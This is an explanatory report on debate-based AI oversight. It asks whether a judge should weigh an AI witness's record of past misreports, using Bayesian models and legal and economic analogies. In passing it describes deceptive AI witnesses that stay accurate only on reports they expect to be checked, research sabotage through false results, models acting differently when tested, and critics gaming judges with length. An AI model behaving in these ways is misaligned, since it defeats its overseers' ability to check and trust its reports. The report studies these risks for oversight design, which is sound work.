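# Evidence of an AI witness's past unreliability in debate-based oversight

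## The judge, the AI witness and the challenger

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer to accept. If one debater has a history of false reports, its opponent may try to cite that history. Such evidence is about the debater and bears only indirectly on the question in dispute. It is unsettled when a judge should hear it and when hearing it makes verdicts more accurate.

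Suppose an AI system reports that a large software change has passed its security review. The judge must approve or refuse the change but cannot repeat the review, because there is too much code and the judge lacks the expertise to assess parts of it. A second AI system, whose job is to contest the report, shows the judge three earlier security reviews by the first system. In each one, the first system reported a pass, but engineers later found that the code should have failed. The judge does not know how many other reviews the first system got right.

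The system that makes a report is the witness, and the system that contests it is the challenger. A misreport is a report that later proves false, whatever the reason, and a witness's reliability is the probability that its reports of a given kind are true. Lawyers use the word impeachment for an attack on a witness's credibility rather than on the claim. The courtroom comparison has some precedent among AI researchers. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, Bowman (2023) took a question from a listener who preferred something like scientific peer review. He replied that peer review works because we are confident that people believe what they argue for. He did not want to assume that about language models, so his view was closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

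### Scalable oversight and the debate proposal

Researchers call the judge's problem scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The judge in the software case may be able to check any ten lines of the change, but not to check all of it or to know which ten lines matter.

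*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping the judge by adding a second AI system as strong as the first. The two systems play a zero-sum game. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without listing all the merits of the two places. If both players are strong, where the argument ended is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.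 In the software case, the challenger might name one function that passes unchecked input to a database. The witness might answer that another function has already cleaned that input, and the challenger might then show a route through the code that skips the cleaning. The judge then needs to read only a few lines of code to decide.

Irving and his co-authors based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer has a flaw somewhere, and an opponent that gains by exposing flaws will look for it. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and self-play training, in which a system plays repeatedly against itself, should push both sides towards honesty. They wrote that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

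They also gave an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In the analogy, the judge is an efficient algorithm H that answers yes or no. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q. A judge who hears one supporting statement x can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which asks whether some statement makes the judge say yes. Adding a challenger's reply y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which asks whether some statement makes the judge say yes whatever the reply. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debate before a suitable judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomially bounded memory. An efficient judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, which most theorists believe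 to be far smaller.

H takes only the question and the statements of the present debate as inputs. Admitting the three earlier reviews would give the judge another input, a record r. The judge doesn't need r in the idealised game, because optimal play already brings out the right answer. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that remember earlier debates and argued that memory doesn't change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game a debater can do no better than to treat each debate as a separate game. That argument concerns how ideal debaters should play. A real challenger may fail to find the flaw, or a real judge may fail to follow the last step, and the witness's history could then provide information that the debate did not. Any case for admitting a record has to start from such failures.

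### Consultancy

To test whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with human experts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their version of consultancy, the judge sees two possible answers and talks with a single consultant, who is randomly assigned the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument per round in both conditions. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Judges reached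 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

Assigned answers suit an experiment but are a poor match for the software case, where nobody told the witness to report a pass. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a closer setup called open consultancy, in which a system produces its own answer and then argues for it. The software case without the challenger is an open consultancy. The paper's debate condition adds a critic that is free to agree or disagree.

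This difference also determines what can count as a track record. A consultant that was assigned the wrong answer and defended it well has followed its instructions, so a list of such cases would be no evidence of how reliable it is when it gives its own answer. The original proposal avoids this problem because its debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one.

### What a challenger can offer

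A challenger may offer evidence against the claim itself. In the software case, this would be the route through the code that skips the cleaning step. If the judge can verify that route, it settles the matter regardless of how often the witness has been wrong before.

A challenger may also point to contradictions within the present debate. For example, the witness may say early on that it ran its tests on every part of the change, and later, under questioning, that two parts were out of scope. The judge can see from the transcript that these statements conflict, without any outside knowledge. Several designs try to produce such contradictions. Irving and his co-authors ran a small game with images of digits, in which the liar did worse when it had to commit to its false answer in advance. Some later protocols let a challenger question a copy of the witness from an earlier point in the same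 debate. A contradiction damages the witness's credibility, but it usually also points to a possible problem with the claim, which in this example is that two parts of the change may have gone untested.

This report is about evidence like the three earlier reviews, which are misreports from other occasions. They contain no information about the code now under review, so to use them the judge has to infer from how the witness did then how it probably did this time.

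*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines a closely related problem in philosophy, which is how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), evidence of their interests and biases, and evidence of their track records. Arguments are hard for a novice to judge because most of an expert's premises are esoteric, meaning that they belong to the expert's field and the novice cannot determine whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. The novice can also observe how the experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise,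 though he warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of it.

In one of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have that reason, although every car may have been the colour he named. A past misreport is weaker evidence against a speaker than the blindfold, which shows that he cannot see these cars. The three reviews show that the witness was wrong about other code, at other times, and perhaps in an earlier version.

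### Error and deception

The three misreports might be errors. Suppose the witness's analysis fails on one programming language, and all three changes used it. The judge should then worry if the present change also uses that language, and much less if it does not. Or the witness might have reported tests it never ran, because it earns credit for finished reviews. In that case, the judge should consider whether the witness has the same reason to misreport now, and the programming language doesn't matter. The judge cannot choose between these conclusions knowing only that the three reviews were false.

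Discussions of debate cover both possibilities. Michael and colleagues use "unreliable experts" to mean experts that have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Buhl and colleagues consider a more specific danger, that an AI agent working inside an AI company sabotages research, for example by producing false results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adds that a debater assigned the true answer need not believe it. A report can therefore be sincere but false, or insincere but true. The judge of the software change needs to know only whether this report is true, and would care about the witness's sincerity mainly as a guide to when it will misreport again.

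Deception also makes a record harder to interpret because, unlike error, it can be targeted. A deceptive witness that can guess which of its reports people will check has a reason to be accurate on those and misreport on the rest, so a history made up only of checked reports could make it look more reliable than it is.

### Training and deployment

Judges may hear a debate for two purposes. In training, the verdict becomes a reward that shapes the system's later behavior. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can simply answer without a debate. In deployment, the verdict determines whether to act on a particular report, and so whether the software change goes in.

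*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how debate can be used in training, on mathematics problems. One model writes a solution, the same model in a second role writes a critique, and a weaker model judges. The experimenters sample the judge eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Giving the judge a record of the model's past misreports would cause several problems. Each training step changes the model, so the record would be partly out of date. The solver and the critic share one set of weights, so a record that discredits one equally discredits the other. And a judge that rejects a correct solution because of old mistakes penalises the model for a true report, which the training is meant to reward.

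How much harm such a penalty does is debatable. Elasky and colleagues regard wrongly accepting a bad answer as the worse mistake in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. That is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but rejections based on a witness's record would fall on the same witness repeatedly, whether or not its answers were right. The critic would also adapt. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, so they had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. They did not test attacks on credibility, but training a critic on the judge's verdicts would reward those attacks too if they swayed the judge.

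Most of these difficulties ease in deployment. The witness can stay fixed while its record accumulates, and the judge can do more than answer yes or no, such as hold back the change and request a second review. Bowman expected people to run the full debate with a human judge when they wanted the most reliable answers, and saw it more as a tool for verifying safety, used with a small group of heavily trained judges, than as a product for the public. Training and deployment can also overlap. In the scheme of Buhl and colleagues, every answer given in deployment goes to debate and the developers retrain the system on the results at regular intervals, so a verdict both settles the current question and serves as a training reward.

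### For and against hearing the record

The argument for admitting the three reviews is that they may be the only evidence in the case that the judge can check. The safety of the present code is esoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that the judge can't assess it directly, but it may by now be public knowledge whether the earlier code had holes. Bowman conceded that his form of debate fails when even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Debate theorists also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. A judge who faces these problems and also refuses to consider the witness's history has very little left on which to base a decision.

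However, a record of misreports gives the judge a reason to stop examining the claim. Bowman wanted judges to confirm, without relying on either debater, that the evidence comes from where the debaters say it does and that the logic holds. Elasky and colleagues found debate useful only where the judge treated the critic's speech as a claim to verify. In the two of their five model pairings where debate did not help, once a critic had spoken, judges checked far less and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairings is a small sample, but a record of misreports seems likely to encourage this habit, because it prompts the judge to decide whom to believe. People can be swayed in other ways too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 participants debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and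 padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Of the manipulated debates, the study kept only those that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the usual effect of such devices.

The three misreports can mislead the judge even though they are genuine. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater confined to true statements still chooses which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. A challenger can therefore show three failures and leave out three hundred successes without lying.

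None of these studies showed the judge a debater's history, and one deliberately withheld it. Michael and colleagues hid the debaters' identities until each debate was over. They also released the two speeches of a round together, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

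## What past misreports tell a judge who cannot check the present claim

The three false reviews in the software case should lower the judge's trust by an amount that depends on how many other reviews the witness did and how the challenger found these three. The judge can calculate the effect with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### How a report changes belief

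Let S stand for the claim that the software change is safe, and R for the witness's report that it passed. P(S | R) means the probability of S given R. The probability that the change is safe and the witness reports a pass equals P(S | R) × P(R), and it also equals P(R | S) × P(S). The same holds with "unsafe" in place of "safe". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(R) and leaves:

P(S | R) / P(not S | R) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(R | S) / P(R | not S)]

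The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the change is safe once the judge has heard the report. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, from before the report. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of this report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. As *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) points out, anyone whose three figures do not fit the equation has violated the basic axioms of probability.

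*Modeling Relevance* (Lempert, 1977) uses this formula to explain when evidence is relevant in a trial. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, then learns that the culprit and the defendant both have type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. A guilty defendant would certainly match, and an innocent one would match half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and is irrelevant. Even a rare trait can be relevant, because only the ratio affects the odds. If one in 500 assailants is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 other people, proof that the defendant is an addict doubles the odds of guilt. A juror who wrongly thinks that one in 10,000 other people is an addict will raise the odds twentyfold.

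The simplest assumption is that the witness's errors are symmetric, meaning it reports correctly with probability r whether or not the code change is safe. A report that the change is safe then has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r). If the judge starts from even odds, the posterior odds are also r/(1 − r), so the probability that the change is safe is r. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) gives the example of evidence about a taxi's colour that has a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so even odds become 9:1, a probability of 90%.

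Both assumptions matter. If a judge thought beforehand that only one change in ten was safe, the odds would start at 1:9, and a pass from the same 90% witness would raise them only to even. Errors can also run mostly in one direction. On an even mix of safe and unsafe code, a witness that passes all safe code and half of all unsafe code is right 75% of the time, but its reports of a pass have a likelihood ratio of only 2 and support a 67% probability that the code is safe. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) accounts for this by dividing the probability of a false report by the probability of an accurate one. It calls the result a kind of lie factor, though it also covers honest mistakes. When the lie factor is 1, the report is worthless because the witness is as likely to report a pass for unsafe code as for safe code.

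Past misreports bear on the claim only through the witness's reliability. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) represents the credibility of a source separately from the truth of the hypothesis, and the testimony of a discredited source has little or no effect. Impeachment therefore moves the judge back towards whatever the judge believed before the report, and when r is 0.5, the posterior equals the prior. It gives no positive reason to think that the code is unsafe.

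A report of a pass would count against the code only if r were below 0.5, which some models rule out. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, for instance, defines a less than fully reliable source as better than a randomizer but worse than a truth-teller. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021) compared the leading Bayesian models in *Formal models of source reliability* and found that they differ subtly in their assumptions and resulting behaviour.

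### Three misreports in records of different lengths

The judge does not know r, and a common way to express uncertainty about it is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which gives each value of r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1) and has a mean of a/(a + b). Suppose the judge starts from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.90. This is roughly the belief of someone who has already seen nine correct reports and one false one. When deciding on a single report, the judge can use the mean in place of r, because it equals the chance of a correct report averaged over the possible values of r.

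If the judge now learns of s correct reports and f false ones, the probability of that record for a given r is proportional to r^s × (1 − r)^f. Multiplying this by the starting weights gives Beta(9 + s, 1 + f), so the judge adds s to the first number and f to the second. This assumes that the past reports and the present one are all of the same kind, and that for a given r, one error does not make another more likely.

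Suppose also that the judge approves a change only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.75. With even prior odds, the three misreports then have different effects depending on the rest of the record:

- If the three misreports are the whole record, the judge moves to Beta(9, 4). The mean is 9/13, or 0.69, and the judge refuses the change.
- If the witness made three misreports in ten checked reports, the judge also adds seven correct ones and moves to Beta(16, 4). The mean is 16/20, or 0.80. Trust has fallen, but the judge still approves.
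- If the witness made three misreports in a hundred, the judge adds 97 correct ones and moves to Beta(106, 4). The mean is 106/110, or 0.96, so the judge trusts the witness more than before.

Three misreports in thirty would leave the mean at exactly 0.90, because the judge already expected that error rate. To approve, the judge needs only four correct reports alongside the three false ones, which gives a mean of 13/17, or 0.76. Even in the case where the judge refuses, the change is more likely safe than not.

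The firmness of the starting belief matters as well as its mean. A judge who starts from Beta(90, 10) also expects 90% reliability, but based on ten times as much evidence. After three misreports and no successes, this judge's estimate falls only to 90/103, or 0.87. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) also treats the error rate of testimony as unknown, but confines it to values between 0 and 0.2. A judge who assumed this could never put reliability below 0.80, so no number of misreports would lead to a refusal at a threshold of 0.75.

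### The threshold for acting

The threshold depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Suppose approving an unsafe change causes a loss of L and refusing a safe one causes a loss of B. If p is the probability that the change is safe, approving it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L and refusing it has an expected loss of pB. Approving has the lower expected loss when p is greater than L/(L + B). A threshold of 0.75 therefore means that approving an unsafe change is three times as bad as refusing a safe one.

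A record of past misreports can improve the judge's decision only if it can move the judge's belief past the threshold at which the decision changes. In an example from *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022), a bystander testifies that he saw X shoot Y, and his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the prior odds are 1:2, the testimony raises them to 4:1. If they are 1:10, it raises them only to 1:1.25, which is still too low to convict. In that case the testimony doesn't change the verdict, although its likelihood ratio is the same.

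The software judge is in a similar position. Suppose it can pick past reports at random and learn whether each was true. Checking one report cannot change its decision, because even a misreport only lowers the mean to 9/11, or 0.82. Two misreports lower it to 9/12, exactly the threshold, where approving and refusing have the same expected loss. With three reports, refusing becomes the better choice only if all three are false, which has a probability of 1 in 220 under Beta(9, 1).

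A record that includes misreports can also raise a judge's belief. A judge who starts from Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.70, would refuse the change without any record. A complete record with three misreports in a hundred raises the mean to 104/110, or about 0.95, and reverses the decision. The witness's side may therefore gain most from having the full history in evidence.

### Selected records and selective checks

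Three wrong reports out of three drawn at random are strong evidence against a witness, because a good witness is very unlikely to produce them. A witness with a reliability of 0.90 would get all three wrong with probability 0.001, and a witness with a reliability of 0.70 would do so with probability 0.027. The result is therefore 27 times as likely with the less reliable witness.

Now suppose that the challenger searched a hundred checked reports for three misreports to show. The probability of finding at least three is above 99% at either level of reliability, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the judge learns almost nothing about which kind of witness this is. Even a witness that is right 97% of the time would make three or more misreports in a hundred more often than not.

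A complete record contains all of the witness's past reports that someone has checked, including the correct ones. A selected record contains only the part that one party chooses to show. Treating a selected record as complete resembles a mistake that Lempert describes. A juror who hears that a defendant pleaded guilty and later withdrew the plea may compare how often guilty and innocent people plead guilty, and conclude that the plea is damning. But this juror has left out the withdrawal, which is also part of the evidence. For the software judge, the full evidence is that a challenger who wanted to discredit the witness searched for misreports and presented these three. The judge might also reason that a challenger who had found thirty would have shown more than three, but that depends on the challenger's strategy.

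A judge who doesn't know how long the record is can average over the possible lengths. Suppose the challenger has shown every misreport there is, and the judge initially thinks the complete record is equally likely to contain three, ten or a hundred reports. The judge should then give little weight to the shortest record, because three misreports in three reports was improbable beforehand. Weighting each length by the probability that a record of that length would contain exactly three misreports gives an expected reliability of 0.87, so the judge approves the change. The judge would have refused it if they had treated the three cases as the whole record.

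A complete record can also mislead if the checks were selective. Suppose the witness filed a hundred reports and engineers investigated only the ten that preceded a security incident, of which three proved false. A judge who counts three misreports in ten arrives at 0.80. If the ninety unexamined reports were all correct, the right figure is 0.96. If a deceptive witness is accurate only where it expects a check, the record instead makes it look more reliable than it is.

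Criminologists face the same problem with reconviction statistics. If the police habitually round up people with criminal records, those people will seem to reoffend more than others, whether or not they do. Redmayne (2002), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, looked for evidence that did not depend on whom the police suspected. DNA from a British crime scene then had a 40% chance of matching a sample already on the national database. The database was still new, so he inferred that the police were not overlooking large parts of the offending population, at least for crimes where investigators use DNA. An organisation that deploys an AI witness can more simply check a random sample of the witness's reports, which is a better guide to its reliability than the same number of reports that drew attention by going wrong.

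### Choosing the reference class

The reference class is the set of past reports that the judge counts as the same kind as the present one. Suppose ten of the witness's hundred reviews cover code in one programming language, and all three of its misreports are among those ten. If the judge counts all hundred reviews, the estimated probability that the present report is correct is 0.96. If the present change uses that language and the judge counts only those ten reviews, the estimate is 0.80. If it uses another language and the judge counts only the other ninety, the estimate is 0.99.

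The narrower classes look more relevant, but they contain fewer reports, and a party can choose them to suit its case. If a record can be divided in enough ways, a challenger will usually find a small class where failures cluster by chance. The judge can guard against this by choosing a class before learning where the failures are. Any class can still be narrowed further, however. Redmayne observes that finer evidence could undo any induction, as when two DNA profiles match at every point tested but differ at the next. He adds that this possibility does not always stop people from drawing conclusions.

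His figures on crime suggest that narrow and broad classes can both be informative. People released from custody in England and Wales, whatever their earlier offence, were about 46 times as likely as the general population to commit burglary within two years, and 19 times as likely to commit fraud or forgery. Sexual offences had too few cases to compare, but for the other crimes the multiples were higher still among people who had committed the same crime before. These figures are for people and cannot be applied to AI systems, but the same comparison is possible for an AI witness with enough checked reports.

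The three misreports may also be weaker evidence if the model version has changed since, because retraining might have removed the fault behind them or introduced a new one. *Criminal Record, Character Evidence, and the Criminal Trial* (Lippke, 2008) argues that evidence from a defendant's past has value only if it is relatively fresh and specific. A judge could give reports by the old version less weight, for example by counting each as half a report. With three misreports in ten, the mean would then be 12.5/15, or 0.83, instead of the 0.80 given by full weight. But one half is a guess unless someone has measured how well errors in one version predict errors in the next.

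Stakes can matter more than the task or the version. Suppose a witness reviews routine changes accurately but reports a pass on every important change, safe or not. If most of its work is routine, 97 out of 100 of its reports could easily be correct. But its report on an important change has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should stay at even odds. Uviller (1994), in *Unconvinced, Unreconstructed, and Unrepentant*, made a related point about human witnesses in a dispute with fellow legal scholar Richard Friedman. He thought that people decide whether to lie on the stand mainly by what they stand to gain and how likely they are to be believed, and that next to those considerations a past crime is "like a candle in a halogen beam". He and Friedman agreed that a guilty defendant who testifies will very probably claim innocence, whatever his character. Similarly, a judge who already expects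 the witness to report a pass on unsafe code learns little from hearing that it has done so before.

Whatever class of past reports the judge uses, it contains only reports that somebody was able to check, while the judge is consulting the record because they cannot check the present claim. Claims that are hard to check may also be hard to get right, so even a complete record may overstate how far the judge should trust the present report.

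### From a record to a single occasion

The calculation uses a witness's usual behavior as a guide to what it did this time. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether that is sound. Most developed legal systems routinely tell fact-finders about a defendant's earlier convictions, as Laudan and Allen note, while American law heavily restricts such evidence.

Uviller objected that knowing nine out of ten defendants are guilty makes no difference to jurors, because they still do not know whether the case before them is one of the nine or the tenth. He distinguished two uses of "probable". A forecast for a January day is based on counts of earlier January days, whereas a historian who says that Booth very probably shot Lincoln relies on traces the event left behind. In the software case, an unprotected route through the code would be such a trace, but the three old reviews would not.

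The distinction is a good reason to prefer traces when they exist, but it does not help a judge who has none and must still decide. Suppose a hundred reports come from witnesses that are right nine times in ten, and the judge treats that figure as uninformative and refuses all hundred changes. Under the losses assumed above, the judge loses ninety units by refusing safe changes, when approving everything would have lost thirty. Redmayne likewise finds the epistemological objections to proving individual acts from statistics "none too convincing".

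Another objection is that conduct may be too inconsistent for the record to be a guide. Smith and Gardiner's *Opacity of Character* (2021) reviews the case for situationism, the view in psychology that circumstances determine behaviour more than character does. In an experiment by Darley and Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to be ill. Of those who were in no rush, 63% offered help, against 10% of those who were late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. On this view, knowing that someone cheats customers may not help predict whether they cheat on their taxes.

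Smith and Gardiner argue that the inference is hard even if stable character traits exist. Honesty about money may be a separate trait from honesty in speech, and caution may restrain a dishonest person. One can perhaps conclude from a person's character that they sometimes drive drunk, but to conclude that they did so on a particular night, one would also have to know which traits were at work that night and how the person saw the situation. Redmayne replies, in effect, that prediction does not require any of this. If people with convictions offend far more often than others, the record has predictive value whatever the explanation. This seems right as long as the present case resembles those behind the statistics, but Smith and Gardiner's argument shows that it easily might not.

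Levanon (2019), in *‘Bad character’, tragic errors and deep ignorance*, would exclude evidence of a defendant's past because nobody knows how often it leads to error, and probably nobody can. She therefore applies the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This argument is weaker for an AI witness, because its developers can run the same model on thousands of tasks with known answers and measure how well its earlier misreports predict later ones. No court can do this with a defendant. However, the method works only for tasks whose answers someone knows, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

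Some legal philosophers also want verdicts to be sensitive, as Smith and Gardiner explain. A guilty verdict is sensitive if the court would have acquitted had the defendant been innocent. A judge who refuses the software change only because of the three old reviews would have refused it even if the code were safe, since the reviews would have been the same. A refusal based on a working route through the code is sensitive, because safe code would not contain one. In deployment, a judge who wants to make the fewest harmful mistakes can reasonably accept an insensitive verdict. In training, insensitivity is a more serious problem, because the verdict penalises a true report as readily as a false one.

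## Economic models of attacks on a witness's credibility

A judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly should expect extra evidence to help, or at least do no harm, as long as nobody behaves differently because of it. But a challenger who knows that the judge will hear about old misreports may put less work into examining the present claim, and the witness may change when and how it misreports. Economists have studied these kinds of responses in models of trials, but the models are about human litigants and courts, so only parts of them apply to an AI witness.

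### A malpractice case with and without cross-examination

Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, describe a patient who suffers a complication after treatment and sues the doctor. Care is faulty in 5% of treatments, and faulty care always leads to the complication. When care is good, the complication occurs only in patients with a particular precondition, which 2.5% of patients have. Given only that the complication occurred, the probability that care was faulty is therefore 68%. The court finds for the patient whenever the probability of faulty care is above one half.

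Half of all patients have an old medical record showing whether they had the precondition. If the record shows no precondition, the patient submits it and wins, because only faulty care can then explain the harm. If it shows the precondition, the patient keeps quiet. The doctor can search for the record at some cost, and finds it 70% of the time if it exists. When neither side submits a record, the court puts the probability of faulty care at 0.62 and the patient wins. The patient loses only when the doctor produces a record of the precondition. Across all patients who suffer the complication, the patient prevails with probability 0.881 and the court errs with probability 0.209. (The error figure leaves out a few patients who had the precondition, received faulty care and lost. With them it is 0.215.)

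Now suppose the doctor's lawyer may cross-examine a patient who has submitted nothing. A patient who is hiding a record always fails the questioning. A patient with nothing to hide sometimes fails too, at a rate that depends on the lawyer's line of questioning. The court knows this false-positive rate and takes it into account. If the rate is 0.257, a failure lowers the probability of faulty care to exactly 0.5, which is low enough for the doctor to win. The patient's chance of winning falls to 0.702, but the court's error rate stays at 0.209 because the new mistakes against patients offset the mistakes against doctors that the questioning prevents.

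The doctor can do better still by saving the cost of searching, since every patient who hides a record will fail the questioning anyway. The court expects this and becomes more suspicious of patients who submit nothing, because the doctor's failure to produce a record is no longer some evidence that the patient is hiding nothing. A more suspicious court takes less persuading, so the lawyer can switch to harsher questioning, with a false-positive rate of 0.923. In this equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior, the patient prevails with probability 0.369 and the court errs with probability 0.334.

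These last figures contain a small error. Under Fluet and Lanzi's formula, a rate of 0.923 gives faulty care a probability of 0.509, so the patient would still win. The rate that gives exactly 0.5 is 0.857. The patient then prevails with probability 0.402, and the court errs with probability 0.322. A court that considered only the harm and found for every patient would err equally often, so once the doctor stops searching, the cross-examination does not make the court more accurate.

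In the general model, both parties pay to gather evidence, and cross-examination can discourage both from gathering it. The party who may face questioning knows that an honest report could look deceitful, so evidence is worth less to that party. If questioning is good enough at catching concealment, this party also searches less than it would without cross-examination.

### Questions from the witness's own side

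Fluet and Lanzi then allow re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions. Without re-examination, the cross-examiner chooses questions that group truthful witnesses with deceitful ones, and includes as many truthful witnesses as the court will tolerate. The re-examiner can separate them again by asking the question the cross-examiner avoided. Expecting this, the cross-examiner counts an answer as a failure only if that answer by itself is strong enough evidence of concealment. The result is the same as if a neutral and equally skilled examiner had asked the questions.

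In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, the court is right with probability 0.737 when neither side may question the other, 0.720 with cross-examination alone, and 0.740 when re-examination is also allowed. Re-examination cuts the false-positive rate from 24% to 3%, but it also cuts the share of concealment caught from 75% to 49%. In another example, the questions are worse at distinguishing concealment from honesty. The court then does best with no questioning, at 0.737, compared with 0.721 for cross-examination alone and 0.733 for both. The differences are small, partly because Fluet and Lanzi assumed that the parties' efforts respond only weakly to incentives. In all the cases with questioning, the defendant searches less than when nobody may ask questions, so re-examination undoes only part of the harm from cross-examination.

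### From hidden evidence to old misreports

In this model, the patient withholds evidence about the present case, but nobody lies or has a history of lying. The questioning works because its outcome depends on what the patient did this time, whereas the three old misreports in the software case do not depend on what the witness did this time. We therefore cannot infer anything about impeachment by past misreports from the error rates.

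However, the step in which the doctor stops searching does apply to AI debate. It requires only that searching takes effort and that one side can win just by attacking the witness's credibility. A record of misreports may displace other evidence even more readily than cross-examination does, because a challenger can compile it once and use it in every later debate.

Suppose the witness has passed 100 software changes, of which 70 are safe. A challenger that searches finds the flaw in 80% of unsafe changes and never finds one in a safe change. As before, approving an unsafe change loses three units and refusing a safe one loses one, so the judge approves only if the probability of safety is above 0.75. A judge who has seen no record and puts that probability at 0.90 approves unless the challenger shows a flaw. The challenger must therefore search to win, and it exposes 24 of the 30 unsafe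 changes. The judge wrongly approves the other six and loses 18 units. A judge who has seen an accurate and complete record puts the probability at 0.70 and may refuse every change immediately. The challenger then has no need to search, and the judge, though better informed, loses 70 units by refusing the 70 safe changes.

Another outcome is possible. If the judge expects the challenger to search, the challenger's silence raises the probability that the change is safe to 70/76, or 0.92, and the judge should approve. The challenger must then search to win, as the judge expected. If the judge expects no search, the judge learns nothing from silence and refuses, so the challenger can win without searching and that expectation is also correct. Fluet and Lanzi find a similar pair of equilibria even without cross-examination, and the one in which the defendant searches produces fewer errors.

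Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, suggest that a court can steer the parties towards the better outcome by announcing during the proceedings how it will rule if nobody submits anything further. The software judge could announce that the record alone will not lead to a refusal. If the challenger believes the announcement, this would keep it searching without hiding the record from the judge.

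Debate also has a counterpart to re-examination. If the challenger shows three misreports, the witness's side can show the 97 correct reports, as long as it has the same access to the logs. Fluet and Lanzi expect a less capable re-examiner to undo only part of the cross-examiner's distortion. Even a perfect reply would correct only the judge's estimate of the witness's reliability, and the search that the challenger skipped would still not have been done.

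### How relevant evidence can mislead a rational jury

In the malpractice example, everyone correctly predicts what everyone else will do. Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, drop this assumption. Their jurors apply Bayes' rule and know that the litigants are rational, but have to guess which litigants would choose to show a given piece of evidence, and can guess wrong.

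Suppose a man accused of robbing a shop has a video that places him in a stadium 20 miles away, 40 minutes before the crime. At face value the video favours innocence, because it is more likely to exist if he is innocent. But his decision to show it may also be evidence. If jurors think that only a guilty man would prepare an alibi and be eager to present it, they will hold the video against him. An innocent defendant who fears this reaction will withhold the video, and a guilty one who does not fear it will show it. If the jurors in fact take the video as a sign of innocence, it will mislead them, even though everyone has acted rationally on their own beliefs.

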